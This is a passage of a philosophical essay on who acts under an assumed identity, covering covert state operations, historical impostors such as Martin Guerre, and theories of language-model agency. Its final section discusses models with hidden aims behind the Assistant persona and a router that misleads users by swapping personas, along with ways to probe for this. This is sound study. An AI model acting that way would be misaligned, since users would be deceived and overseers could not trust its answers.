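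Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, gives a modern version of Hobbes's idea. When a company's spokesperson announces layoffs, the company has announced them. Ludwig thinks this requires the company to have authorised her and the audience to recognise that she is speaking as its spokesperson. The company need not have intended every detail. If a man gives a woman power of attorney to manage his investments, he buys whatever shares she buys in his name, but he doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares.

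On Ludwig's account, an undercover officer cannot announce anything for his government because his audience doesn't recognise his role. A bomb, however, works whether or not anyone recognises who sent it. Ludwig also says that people are agents of whatever their acts cause, although some verbs require them to act directly. "Butter" is one, since nobody can butter his own bread by having someone else do it. "Sink" doesn't seem to be that sort of verb, so a government can sink a ship by ordering its officers to do it in secret.

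### What makes an act a state's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. Courts often rely on the articles, although they are not a treaty.

Under article 4, anything a state's organs do in their official capacity is an act of the state. These organs include ministries, courts, intelligence services and even individual constables. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their powers or disobey instructions, provided they are acting in an official capacity. In one older case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman called Caire and, when they failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. An international commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used the means it gave them.

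Under Article 8, the conduct of people who are not officials is the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986, when it considered American support for the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. It held that paying and equipping the rebels did not by itself make their abuses acts of the United States. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed the abuses.

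Under article 11, a state can also take on an act afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it as its own, but praising the act is not enough. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders decided to keep the hostages. The court held that this decision turned the occupation into an act of Iran.

Under the articles, whether an act is a state's depends on whom the person worked for, who instructed him, and what the government did afterwards. No article mentions the name he used. After Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires in 1960, Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, described them to the Security Council as a "volunteer group". If they were acting on Israel's instructions, calling them volunteers did not change whose act it was.

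A cover identity creates a difficulty under article 7. To decide whether a disobedient official was acting in an official capacity, lawyers often ask whether he *appeared* to have the state's authority, and an officer posing as a tourist doesn't. The Caire case suggests asking instead whether he used means that the state had given him for his job. A false passport from his service would be an example, at least if he used it for the operation and not for private purposes.

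### The Turenges

On 10 July 1985 two explosive devices sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland Harbour. Fernando Pereira, a photographer on board, drowned. New Zealand police soon arrested a couple who had entered the country on false Swiss passports as Mr and Mrs Turenge, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). Papers Past's *French couple give names* reports that their lawyer later gave a court their correct names. "Alain Turenge" was Alain Mafart, a major in the French army, and "Sophie Turenge" was Dominique Prieur, a captain.

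The two were agents of France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE. According to the United Nations' *Case concerning the difference between New Zealand and France* (1990), the record of a later arbitration, the French prime minister confirmed in September 1985 that DGSE agents had sunk the ship under orders. That made it easy to attribute the sinking to France, but different facts would have made it harder. The table applies the 2001 articles to the actual case and to some invented ones.

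| Who sank the ship | Article | An act of France? |
|---|---|---|
| DGSE officers following orders (the actual case) | 4 | Yes |
| DGSE officers whose orders were only to watch it | 7 | Yes, if they acted in an official capacity |
| Private divers whom the DGSE hired and instructed | 8 | Yes |
| Private saboteurs whom France praised afterwards | 11 | No |
| Private saboteurs whose act France adopted as its own | 11 | Yes |

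The saboteurs could have travelled as the Turenges in every row without changing any of the answers.

In November 1985 Mafart and Prieur pleaded guilty to manslaughter and to wilfully damaging the ship. The prosecution accepted that they had not placed the explosives themselves and had not meant to kill anyone. The chief justice sentenced them to ten years for the manslaughter and seven years for the damage, to be served concurrently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 French Agents Get 10 Years in Ship Bombing* (1985), he said people who came to the country to do such things could not expect to "return home as heroes".

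Papers Past's *Full text of ruling by Secretary-General* (1986) records that France wanted the pair back and argued that their imprisonment was unjustified, particularly because they had acted under military orders and France was ready to apologise and pay. Hobbes had similarly argued that if an actor has bound himself to obey and the author orders him to do wrong, the author, not the actor, breaks the law of nature. New Zealand replied that the sinking was a serious crime as well as a breach of international law, and that freeing the pair would undermine its courts.

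The two governments asked the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, for a binding decision. He ruled in July 1986 that France must apologise and pay New Zealand $7 million, roughly midway between the two sides' proposals. Mafart and Prieur were to spend three years at a French military base on the Pacific island of Hao, and could leave only if both governments agreed. Neither government trusted the other much. New Zealand's prime minister explained that France paid while the officers were still in the air and in New Zealand's custody, so that the plane could turn back if France broke its word (*Mafart and Prieur reach Hao at start of three-year stay*, Papers Past).

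France brought both officers home early, Mafart for medical treatment and Prieur because she was pregnant and her father was dying. New Zealand took France to arbitration. In 1990 the tribunal accepted that Mafart's evacuation was justified, but found that France had broken its obligations by not sending him back and by removing Prieur. It did not order France to return them, because the three years had run out. By then nobody disputed whose act the sinking was, and the tribunal was judging what the French government had done under its own name.

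### When the state denies it

States rarely admit to such acts. Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer who had accused his old service of mass murder, died in London in November 2006 of poisoning with radioactive polonium-210. The European Court of Human Rights case about his death, *Case of Carter v. Russia* (2021), uses the name his widow had adopted in Britain. Andrei Lugovoy and Dmitry Kovtun, who met him for tea at a London hotel, had no cover identities. He knew them as business contacts, by their real names.

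Investigators traced the polonium through hotel rooms, aircraft seats and a football stadium where Lugovoy had watched a match. One of the highest readings came from inside the spout of a teapot in the hotel bar. The traces were strong evidence that the two men had poisoned Litvinenko, but they did not show whom the men were working for. The Court reasoned that neither man had a personal motive, and that private killers were unlikely to have access to polonium. It considered whether they had been part of a rogue operation, but only Russia had the information that could support this, and it had refused to hand over documents. Michigan Public (2021) quotes the Court's finding that it "cannot but conclude" that they had acted as Russia's agents.

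In effect, once the evidence pointed clearly enough to Russia, the Court expected Russia to explain it. *Moscow killed Litvinenko, European court rules* (Siddique and Roth) reports that the Court found Russia had made no serious attempt to rebut the findings of a British inquiry. The Russian judge, Dedov (2021), disagreed in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Dedov*, seeing reasonable doubt both about the men's involvement and about whether they were agents of the state. But a state that could defeat every claim by withholding its files would never be responsible for a secret operation. Convicting a person on the strength of his silence does seem harsh, but this was not a criminal trial of Russia.

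Cover names are more prominent in the Salisbury case. In March 2018 someone put a nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a Russian officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter were poisoned but survived. British prosecutors charged two men under the names on their passports, Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov, which police believed were aliases. The men told Russian television that they were tourists who had come to see the cathedral.

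The investigative group Bellingcat used leaked records to identify them as Alexander Mishkin and Anatoliy Chepiga, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Their passports had almost consecutive numbers, and Bellingcat found no trace of either identity before 2009. A private criminal can buy a forged passport but would struggle to get a genuine one in an invented name. The way someone obtained a cover name can therefore help to prove that he worked for a state, although the name itself plays no part in the test for attribution. Zagaris (2021), in *European Court of Human Rights Finds Russia Responsible for Assassination of Litvinenko*, notes that Britain named a third suspect, Denis Sergeev, on the day of the *Carter* judgment.

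No international court has ruled on the Salisbury attack. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after spraying herself with the nerve agent from a discarded perfume bottle. A public inquiry into her death concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies any involvement.

### The officer's own liability

The International Law Commission's articles leave open whether the officer is also liable. A state remains responsible even if it punishes him, and he generally cannot escape liability by saying that he acted for the state. New Zealand's position on this point was better than Hobbes's, because if orders from Paris had been a complete defence in Auckland, any government could have authorised crimes in any other country. The philosopher Miguel Garcia-Godinez similarly treats those who give the authority and those who act on it as each responsible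 for their own contributions.

Immunity can protect an officer without implying that somebody else committed the act. If a spy is posted abroad as a diplomat, the host country's criminal courts cannot try him unless his own government agrees, so the host usually expels him instead. The Turenges, posing as private travellers, had no such protection. Officials also have some immunity for official acts, but lawyers dispute whether it covers secret operations on another state's territory. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence of kidnapping a cleric in Milan for the CIA. Several of the names in the case were thought to be aliases. The court found that three other Americans had diplomatic immunity, but an appeal court later convicted them too.

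Authorisation can also make the act lawful, at least under domestic law. Britain's Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021 applies to undercover officers and informers, defined as people who use a relationship to obtain information secretly. Before the Act, MI5 could authorise an agent to take part in a crime, but prosecutors could still charge him if they decided that a prosecution was in the public interest. The Act makes conduct within a valid authorisation "lawful for all purposes".

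The official who gives the authorisation must believe it is necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime, for preventing disorder, or for the country's economic well-being. The authorisation must also be proportionate, and the official must consider whether lawful conduct could achieve the same thing. The official has to notify a judicial commissioner within seven days, but doesn't need the commissioner's approval in advance. Parliament rejected a list of crimes that nobody could authorise. Ministers argued that gangs would use such a list to test suspected informers, and that human rights law already set limits. Critics replied that Canada's system works with such a list.

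If the Act had existed in 1972 and a senior officer had validly authorised HN298 to sit down in front of the rugby team's coach, HN298 would still have obstructed the highway, but he would have committed no offence. The other protesters, doing the same thing beside him, would not have had that protection. Authorisation therefore changes whether an act is a crime, not who performed it. It also does not bind a foreign court, so a signed permit from Paris would not have protected the Turenges in New Zealand.

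### A family under cover

Some intelligence officers, known as illegals, spend years abroad posing as ordinary citizens of a third country. Artem Dultsev and Anna Dultseva lived in Slovenia as an Argentine couple, Ludwig Gisch and María Rosa Mayer Muños. He ran a small technology company and she ran an online art gallery. They had a daughter and a son, who spoke Spanish with them. Slovenian police arrested the parents in December 2022. On 31 July 2024 they pleaded guilty to spying, and the next day the family flew to Moscow in a large prisoner exchange between Russia and the West. The children, aged eleven and eight, learned that they were Russian only on the plane, according to the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov. Putin met the family at the airport and greeted the children in Spanish.

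Dultsev was the man who took the children to school, whatever name the teachers used for him, and he was their father inside the cover and outside it. This was so even though he and Anna used their own names and language with almost nobody for years, and on most days probably did nothing as Artem and Anna that they did not also do as Ludwig and María. He differed from the man he claimed to be mostly in his history and loyalties. Even on a day when he was only running his company, Dultsev would have gone to Moscow if Russia had told him to, whereas Ludwig Gisch would have had no reason to go.

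A life like this also makes it hard to separate official acts from private ones. Having breakfast with one's children is usually private, but an ordinary family life also made the couple's cover believable. It makes more sense to count as official only what the parents did because of their mission, since counting every act that helped the cover would make Russia responsible even for family breakfasts. The parents would presumably have fed their children anyway. They would have had no reason to let them grow up believing they were Argentine, so Russia shares responsibility for that deception with the parents who carried it out.

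## Impostors who lived as someone else for years

In 1556 Arnaud du Tilh, a peasant from Gascony in south-west France, came to the village of Artigat and said he was Martin Guerre. Unlike a spy under deep cover, he had no government to supply his papers and perhaps bring him home. He lived in Artigat for more than three years with Guerre's wife, on Guerre's land, and nearly persuaded a court to let him stay.

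### The two Martin Guerres

The real Martin Guerre had disappeared eight years earlier, after stealing grain from his father. He left behind a baby son and his wife, Bertrande de Rols, who could not remarry while he might be alive. Most of what we know about the case comes from *Arrest Memorable*, an account published in 1561 by Jean de Coras, one of the judges.

A law clerk, Guillaume Le Sueur, also wrote about the trial. *On the Lame* (Davis, 1988) cites his description of Bertrande's first meeting with Arnaud, at an inn near Artigat. She hung back until he mentioned some white hose Martin had left in a chest on the day he went away. Then she embraced Arnaud and said his beard had confused her. In the village he greeted people by name and reminded them of things they had done together ten or twenty years before. He later admitted that two of Martin's friends had coached him.

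The family's trouble began when Arnaud sold some of the Guerre land and asked Martin's uncle, Pierre, to account for what the land had earned in Martin's absence. Pierre began telling people that Arnaud was an impostor. The village shoemaker said that Martin had worn a larger size, and a passing soldier said that the real Martin had lost a leg fighting for Spain. Bertrande defended Arnaud, and when Pierre and his sons-in-law beat him, she shielded him with her body.

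In January 1560, Pierre had Arnaud arrested in Bertrande's name but without her permission. Pierre and his wife, who was Bertrande's mother, threatened to turn Bertrande out of the house, and Bertrande agreed to be the plaintiff. The judge at Rieux, the nearest town with a court, found Arnaud guilty and sentenced him to death. Arnaud appealed to the Parlement of Toulouse, the region's highest court.

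The judges at Toulouse found the case very difficult. Witnesses disagreed about scars, warts and teeth, and Martin's sisters said the prisoner was their brother. The prisoner remembered Martin's life almost perfectly, including details of the marriage bed that matched what Bertrande had told the court separately. The judges were inclined to believe him when a man with a wooden leg arrived and said he was Martin Guerre. Pierre, the sisters and Bertrande all recognised the new arrival.

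On 12 September 1560 the court condemned Arnaud for "imposture and false supposition of name and person and adultery". He confessed four days later, and the executioner hanged him in Artigat and burned his body.

Bertrande remained Martin's wife throughout. The court's president scolded Martin for deserting her and Bertrande for believing the impostor too easily, and told her to ask her husband's pardon. According to Finlay's *The Refashioning of Martin Guerre* (1988), the court also declared her child by Arnaud legitimate, even though Arnaud had just been condemned for adultery. Church law had long protected children if at least one parent honestly believed in the marriage, so the child's position depended on what Bertrande had believed.

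### Whether Bertrande knew

Coras's book presents Bertrande as a victim. The historian Natalie Zemon Davis argued in *The Return of Martin Guerre* (1983) that Bertrande became Arnaud's accomplice. Robert Finlay replied that Davis had invented this version of Bertrande, and Davis answered him in the same journal issue.

The dispute matters because the kind of role Arnaud was playing depends on whether Bertrande knew he was an impostor. If he deceived her, the role was hidden from her, and she was like the wife in *Dee*, who took another man for her husband. Coras discussed whether she had been raped by deception. If she knew, the role was open at home, and she and Arnaud were deceiving the court together.

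Davis offers four reasons for thinking Bertrande knew that Arnaud was not her husband, Martin. Arnaud could hardly have recognised so many villagers without help from inside the family. Almost all the witnesses who compared the two men described Martin as taller and thinner. Bertrande defended Arnaud for months while the evidence against him mounted, then changed sides within a day without learning anything new. In court, her intimate memories always matched his, although she could have exposed him at any time by mentioning something he didn't know.

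Finlay thinks that a woman who had slept with her husband for only a few months, eight years earlier, could easily have mistaken another man for him, especially after her husband's sisters had welcomed the man. He also doubts that an accomplice would have brought a criminal charge that could get her partner hanged, when she could have refused to. He thinks she was loyal to the man she believed was her husband until she saw the real one and realised her mistake.

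The matching testimony, which Davis considers perhaps her strongest evidence, is weaker than it looks. A wife who believed that Arnaud was Martin would naturally have talked about their early life together, and he had more than three years to listen. If she still believed in him at the trial, she had no reason to trap him. Arnaud's height is harder to explain, because he was shorter than Martin. Coras suggested that people thought Martin had filled out with age, but aging doesn't usually make a man in his twenties shorter.

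Finlay's claim that nobody at the time questioned Bertrande's good faith is weak. Davis quotes Coras as writing that whether to condemn her was one of the hardest questions the judges faced. Martin also told her in court that his uncle and sisters might have an excuse, but that a wife must know her husband.

A seminar at the University of Iowa went further than Davis and proposed that everyone who mattered in Artigat had known from the start that Arnaud was an impostor and had agreed to let him fill an empty place in the family. Davis objected that the village was so bitterly divided that somebody would have said so at the trial. She allows for different degrees of knowing, from doubts a person barely notices to an explicit agreement. That is probably the safest view of Bertrande. She had good reasons to doubt Arnaud, but her reasons to keep quiet were stronger, since without him she was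 neither a wife nor a widow. But there is no direct evidence that she and Arnaud made a pact.

### The surgeon of HMCS *Cayuga*

Ferdinand Demara, an American with no medical degree, joined the Royal Canadian Navy in 1951 using the credentials of Joseph Cyr, a doctor he had met in New Brunswick. The navy made him a surgeon lieutenant and sent him to the destroyer HMCS *Cayuga*, then serving in the Korean War. That September he operated on South Korean fighters wounded in a raid. Newspapers reported his work, and the story reached the real Dr Cyr. The navy discharged Demara without prosecuting him.

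This outline is well established, but many of the best-known details come from *The Great Impostor* (1959), a biography by Robert Crichton. Crichton relied heavily on what Demara told him, and Demara had spent most of his adult life lying about himself. In the familiar version, Demara shut himself in his cabin with a surgical textbook while the crew prepared the wounded men, then removed a bullet from near one man's heart and saved every patient. The number of patients varies between retellings, and it is hard to check how they did after they left the ship.

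Demara operated on the patients, although his commission was in Cyr's name. Cyr was thousands of miles away, and any patient who survived owed it to Demara's surgery.

### Acts that need a status

Taking out a bullet requires skill and ploughing a field requires strength, but neither requires a person to hold a particular position. Arnaud could therefore plough a field while living as Martin Guerre, and an unlicensed person can perform an operation even if the law forbids it.

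Other acts require a particular status. Only an owner, or someone acting for him, can normally sell land, and only a judge can pass sentence. An impostor without that status can say the words and sign the papers, but he has not done what he appears to have done. Arnaud took money for Guerre land and handed the land over. He had no right to sell it, so in Austin's terms the sale misfired, and Coras called what Arnaud did theft.

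Arnaud really shared a house with Bertrande and brought up children with her, but he was never her husband, however well he behaved, because she had married somebody else.

Some acts require both skill and official status. Suppose Demara had examined a sailor and certified him unfit for duty. The examination needed only skill, and Demara might have got the diagnosis right, but the certificate was valid only if he was a medical officer. The navy had appointed the man who turned up, much as the jeweller in *Phillips v Brooks* had sold to the man in his shop, but it had done so because of another man's degree.

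In cases about treatment, English courts have distinguished a lack of professional status from a lack of skill. In 1998 the Court of Appeal quashed a dentist's convictions for assaulting patients she had treated while suspended from practice. The patients had been wrong about her registration, but not about her identity or what she was doing to them. Two years later, the same court upheld the convictions of a man without medical training who had examined women's breasts, supposedly for research. The women had agreed to a medical examination, which he was not qualified to give.

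### When the law saves the act

If acts that require a certain status were always void when an impostor performed them, the people who had trusted him would suffer most. The Roman jurist Ulpian discussed Barbarius Philippus, a runaway slave who became a praetor, a magistrate in charge of the courts. Slaves could not hold that office. Ulpian asked whether all of Philippus's decrees were therefore void and concluded that they should stand, because this was more humane to the people who had brought cases before him.

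American and English courts reach similar results through the *de facto officer doctrine*. It treats the official acts of someone who appears to hold an office as valid for the public, even if he does not lawfully hold it.

The leading American case is *State v. Carroll*, which Connecticut's highest court decided in 1871. The judge of the city court in New Haven was absent, and a justice of the peace sat in his place under a statute that let the clerk call one in. This substitute convicted Carroll, who argued that the statute was unconstitutional and that the man was not a judge. Chief Justice Thomas Butler held that the conviction stood even if Carroll was right about the statute.

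Butler gave four situations in which the doctrine applies:

1. The person has no known appointment, but his reputation, or the public's acceptance of him, leads people to deal with him as the officer.
2. He has a valid appointment but has missed a required step, such as taking an oath.
3. His appointment is void because he was not eligible, or because those who chose him lacked the power, and the public doesn't know this.
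4. His appointment rests on a statute that a court has not yet declared unconstitutional.

Barbarius, the runaway slave who became praetor in Rome, would count as a de facto officer because he was appointed to the office, though ineligible for it. A complete impostor would have to rely on the public having accepted him as the officer, and courts have been less willing to protect the acts of someone who takes over an office without any appointment.

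Butler argues that people who come before a judge cannot investigate his appointment first, and that nobody could safely rely on a court if a defect in the appointment made his judgments worthless. The state can still remove him in a separate case over his right to the office. The doctrine is meant to protect the public rather than reward the officer, who usually cannot use it to claim his salary.

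The de facto officer doctrine has limits. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court held that nobody can be a de facto officer if the office itself does not exist. County commissioners in Tennessee had issued bonds, but the statute that created their board was invalid, so the bonds were too. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the same court refused to apply the doctrine against a member of the Coast Guard who had challenged the appointment of his appeal judges while his case was still before them, and so had not relied on their apparent authority.

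Bertrande's child benefited from a concern for people who act in good faith, and English marriage law has a similar rule for Church of England weddings. If an impostor poses as a vicar, the marriage is void only if the couple knew that he was not in holy orders.

Whether an act is valid doesn't affect who performed it, as with Blenkarn's void contract for handkerchiefs. If Barbarius's decrees were valid, they bound people because Romans had honestly believed he was a praetor, which didn't require a free citizen called Barbarius to exist.

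### Whether the role becomes the man

Davis thinks that Arnaud partly remade himself as Martin Guerre, and calls this "self-fashioning". Arnaud had been a dissolute young man, but in Artigat he lived quietly and managed his affairs well. He could have taken the money and left, but he stayed for years and put money back into the Guerre holdings. Even after the whole family had recognised the man with the wooden leg as Martin, Arnaud still insisted that he was Martin. He interrupted the president during sentencing, and took back his own name only on the morning of his execution.

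Finlay sees Arnaud as only a clever fraud. An impostor who wanted to keep the farm had good reason to behave well on it, and a greedy one would ask Pierre for the money it had earned. Arnaud's stubbornness in court also has a simpler explanation, since he faced death if he admitted the truth. Davis replies that by then all hope was gone. But Arnaud had nearly won a few weeks earlier, and in his fear he may have kept hoping after everyone else had stopped.

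Another view is that being Martin Guerre depended largely on what other people granted. *Adapting Historical Identities in Martin Guerre* reports that the literary scholar Stephen Greenblatt proposed that identity depended on property, kinship and religious community. By that measure, Arnaud had most of what made a man Martin Guerre. But the family had granted it to him because they believed, or were willing to say, that he was the man who had left in 1548. When that man came back, even the sisters who had defended Arnaud stopped supporting him.

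Much of this disagreement comes from using "character" to mean both a set of traits and a particular person. Arnaud may well have acquired the traits of the husband he played, such as steadiness and affection for Bertrande. Velleman's improviser becomes hard to distinguish from his part in this way, once the motives he acts on are his own. But practice could not make Arnaud the person who had married Bertrande as a child and lost a leg at Saint-Quentin.

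Demara is a useful comparison because he never stayed in one role for long. Before the navy he was a monk and a college teacher, and afterwards he worked in a Texas prison, each time under a borrowed or invented name. He kept returning to jobs where people would need him and look up to him. The wish to be needed and admired was presumably his own in every role, and later in life he worked as a hospital chaplain under his real name.

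If Arnaud did come to love Bertrande, that would help explain why he asked Martin, from the scaffold, not to treat her badly, but the deception would still be his own act. A man who has become the husband he pretended to be has more reason to tell his wife who he is, and there is no proof that Arnaud ever did.

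## Where theories of language models place the agent

Arnaud du Tilh, who lived in Artigat as Martin Guerre, had his own wishes and his own reasons for lying. It is much less clear what is behind Dana, the persona a collection agency's AI system used when it wrote to a man about £300. The system might have aims of its own, aims only as Dana, or no aims at all. Researchers and philosophers have defended versions of all three answers, often in theatrical terms.

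### The role-play account

In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus posted the essay "Simulators" on the online forum LessWrong. It treated a language model as a simulator that can produce many characters, or *simulacra*. Shanahan and colleagues developed this idea into an account of chatbots as role-players.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improviser rather than an actor in a scripted play, because a language model doesn't settle its part in advance. They illustrate this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other guesses it from yes-or-no answers. Suppose a chatbot has answered that its object is alive, lives on farms and is bigger than a dog. The guesser gives up, and the chatbot says the object was a horse. If the guesser regenerates that answer, the chatbot may say it was a cow, because it never chose an object and each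 answer only had to fit the ones before it. A system that keeps private notes could avoid this by writing down "horse" at the start.

On their account, a chatbot doesn't commit to one character either. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new token rules some of them out. Users can therefore lead a chatbot into a part its developers never planned, such as the rejected lover, a common character in its training data.

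Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three things and make a different claim about the agency of each:

- The *simulator* is the base model with its sampling process and a user interface. It has no agency, and no beliefs or goals, not even simulated ones. Users who trick a chatbot into abusing them have not uncovered its true self, because it doesn't have one.
- The *dialogue agent* is the chatbot that developers get by setting the simulator up for conversation, with a prompt that describes a part. It does act, but "it doesn't act *for itself*".
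- The *simulacrum* is the character. It can role-play having full agency, so it can seem to have goals and to pursue them for its own sake.

On this account, therefore, if anything in the system sent Dana's email, it was the dialogue agent. The account doesn't support the claim that the simulator is the real agent behind Dana, the way an actor is the agent behind Hamlet.

In the claim that adding a prompt to something with no agency produces something that acts, "acts" probably means very little. Shanahan and colleagues note that computer scientists call any software an agent if it takes in information from its surroundings and affects them, as a thermostat program does. Davidson's test requires an act to be intentional under some description, and Shanahan and colleagues deny that a dialogue agent literally has intentions. Someone who accepts both Davidson's test and the role-play account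 should conclude that only the collection agency acted when Dana's email went out.

Shanahan and colleagues are less firm about the distinction once a chatbot can use tools. They write that if its role-play has real effects, through email for example, the difference between role-playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". They are thinking about safety, but the difference still matters for deciding whether the agency merely used a tool or was more like Jones, who got Smith to shoot.

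The account can also sort false statements without deciding whether a chatbot can intend anything. Suppose the man owed nothing. The system may have made up the £300, played an honest debt collector while relying on a wrong figure, or played a dishonest one. Shanahan and colleagues suggest generating the text many times. If the sum keeps changing, the system is making it up. To detect a dishonest role, they suggest comparing what the system tells different people. In their example, a chatbot playing a crooked car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. One person could detect the lies by posing as each buyer in turn.

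All of this is about base models, but commercial chatbots have nearly always had post-training. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how post-training affects their account, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra "may start to break down". That seems right, because if training makes a model write as the same character in almost every conversation, it is harder to regard that character as one of many parts the model might play. Shanahan and colleagues still think it is a mistake to take a post-trained chatbot literally when it says it wants to survive.

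In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan draws on Wittgenstein to argue that words like "conscious" have meaning only through what is public, such as bodies and behaviour. He rejects the idea that consciousness is essentially private and hidden. If "intends" works the same way, then to settle whether Dana intended to frighten the man, people would have to decide whether the word suits what the system does, because no hidden fact inside the system could settle the question. But Shanahan also calls what goes on underneath "radically exotic", which is a reason to hesitate before using the same word for Dana as for a human debt collector.

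Dung and Thormann (2026) find that researchers use the vocabulary of role-play in many different and potentially contradictory ways. For example, a researcher who says that a chatbot role-played a liar might mean that nothing in the chatbot intended to deceive anyone, or that the chatbot deliberately deceived someone by playing a part.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, writing for the AI company Anthropic, think that a base model learns to simulate the people and other figures in its training data. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for instance, it needs some way of tracking what each wants and knows. They think post-training then mainly selects and refines one of these figures, the Assistant. They credit the idea to janus and Shanahan, among others.

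According to the theory, training also changes the Assistant, because rewarding an answer shifts the model towards the sort of character who would give it. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play. The effect of rewarding bad behaviour in training therefore depends on whether somebody asked the model to play that part.

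They think it is reasonable to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as readers do with characters in a novel, even if it is risky to talk that way about the model. They leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system with agency. They define agency roughly as preferring some futures to others, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred future.

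On the *shoggoth* view, named after an alien creature, the model has aims of its own, perhaps ones no human would recognise, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Marks and colleagues point out that an actor could make Hamlet demand higher pay for actors. A shoggoth could likewise distort the Assistant, or stop playing it, but its psychology might be nothing like an actor's.

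The *operating system* view, at the other extreme, holds that the model has no aims and merely runs the Assistant, much as the laws of physics govern everything a person does without using him as a puppet. Post-training may add extras, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but on this view they are not agents, and all the agency belongs to the persona.

On the *router* view, which lies between these, the model always writes as some persona, but a simple mechanism chooses which one. If developers trained a chatbot to keep people talking, the mechanism might learn to change persona whenever a user seemed to be losing interest. Conversations would get longer, although no persona was trying to lengthen them.

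Something more human-like might also exist between the model and the Assistant. On the *actor* view, another persona is playing the Assistant. A faithful actor keeps its own aims out of the performance, so users would never notice it, but an unfaithful actor might let its aims affect what the Assistant does. On the *author* view, the model is producing a whole story in which the Assistant appears. If it is the kind of story in which a decent man slowly becomes a criminal, the Assistant may come to behave badly without having planned to.

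Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that most of the agency is in personas. First, many developers believe that post-training mainly brings out abilities a model already has. Second, a base model can already simulate characters who pursue goals, so adapting one of them is an easier way to satisfy post-training than developing a new kind of agency. They compare this to evolution, which repeatedly adapted the same forelimb bones to new uses.

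On the other hand, programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Whatever pursues victory in them cannot be a persona, because the programs had no text to learn one from. More agency of this kind might appear in language models as developers do more post-training. Marks and colleagues say that they don't know which view is right and that the answer may change.

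### Misleading without a liar

If agency can exist outside the personas, a system might mislead people while every persona in it is honest. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. In their example, developers train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics.

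The model could learn to say it doesn't know who won races at the 2024 Olympics by producing a dishonest Alice, who knows who won and pretends she doesn't. It could also learn to write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when somebody mentions the Games. Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know who won, although Alice would have known.

The user is misled either way, since the system could have given him the answer. A company could do the same with human staff by transferring everyone who asks about refunds to a trainee who has never heard of the refund policy. The trainee doesn't lie, but the callers still don't get their money. Whoever arranged the transfers is the deceiver. The developers are in much the same position because they rewarded the denials, even if they didn't know the model would use Bob to produce them.

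Testing the honesty of whichever persona is answering would not uncover this. An investigator might do better to follow the Olympics question with one about an ordinary event in 2022, which a lying Alice could answer easily and Bob could not. However, a quick enough router might switch back to Alice before the second question is answered.

### Realising a character or playing it

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the comparison with acting. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes him from a Twitter debate, where he wrote that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". He added that role-playing and realizing differ even in behaviour and function. Velleman draws a similar distinction between an improviser who plays a jealous husband and a jealous man who plays himself. If Chalmers is right, there is no other Claude with different motives behind the Assistant.

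Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper on the persona selection model, objected to Chalmers with an example. Suppose a model receives a transcript in which somebody asks John F. Kennedy when he was born, and it writes Kennedy's answer, 1917. It would be odd to say that the model realises Kennedy. Chalmers could say that it realises its own conception of Kennedy, but that sounds very like role-playing him. Yet the model produces the Assistant's lines in the same way, so Chalmers needs to explain why the Assistant is different.

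Lindsey suggested two ways Chalmers might explain the difference between the Assistant and Kennedy. The first is that post-training might have given the Assistant a special position, but Lindsey thinks this is a question for experiments and that much of the evidence counts against it. The second is that the Assistant, unlike Kennedy, has never existed outside the model, so there is nothing more to it than the model's conception of it.

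*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* offers a different reply, which is its author's own and not Chalmers's. A model writing as Kennedy cannot telephone his wife or sign a cheque, as the real Kennedy could, and its fluency in every common programming language is evidence that it is not a president from the 1960s. When it writes as the Assistant, users ask it questions and software runs its code, mostly as the Assistant would expect. The Assistant is therefore a more accurate picture of the system than Kennedy is, and training in which a model acts and receives the results should favour accurate pictures. The post's author doubts that a model trained for long on coding tasks would still take itself for Kennedy, though it seems nobody has tested this.

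This reply shows that a character can fit its performer's real powers well or badly. But a good fit doesn't prove that the performer isn't acting, since a retired boxer can play a retired boxer in a film. A commenter on the post points out that the most accurate picture would be of a model that can produce many personas and has been tuned towards one, which is a description of the model, not the Assistant.

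Dana is between the Assistant and Kennedy. Like the Assistant, she has never existed outside a computer system. If she offers to send the man another copy of his bill, the system can do it. But if she says she will visit him at home, she is in Kennedy's position.

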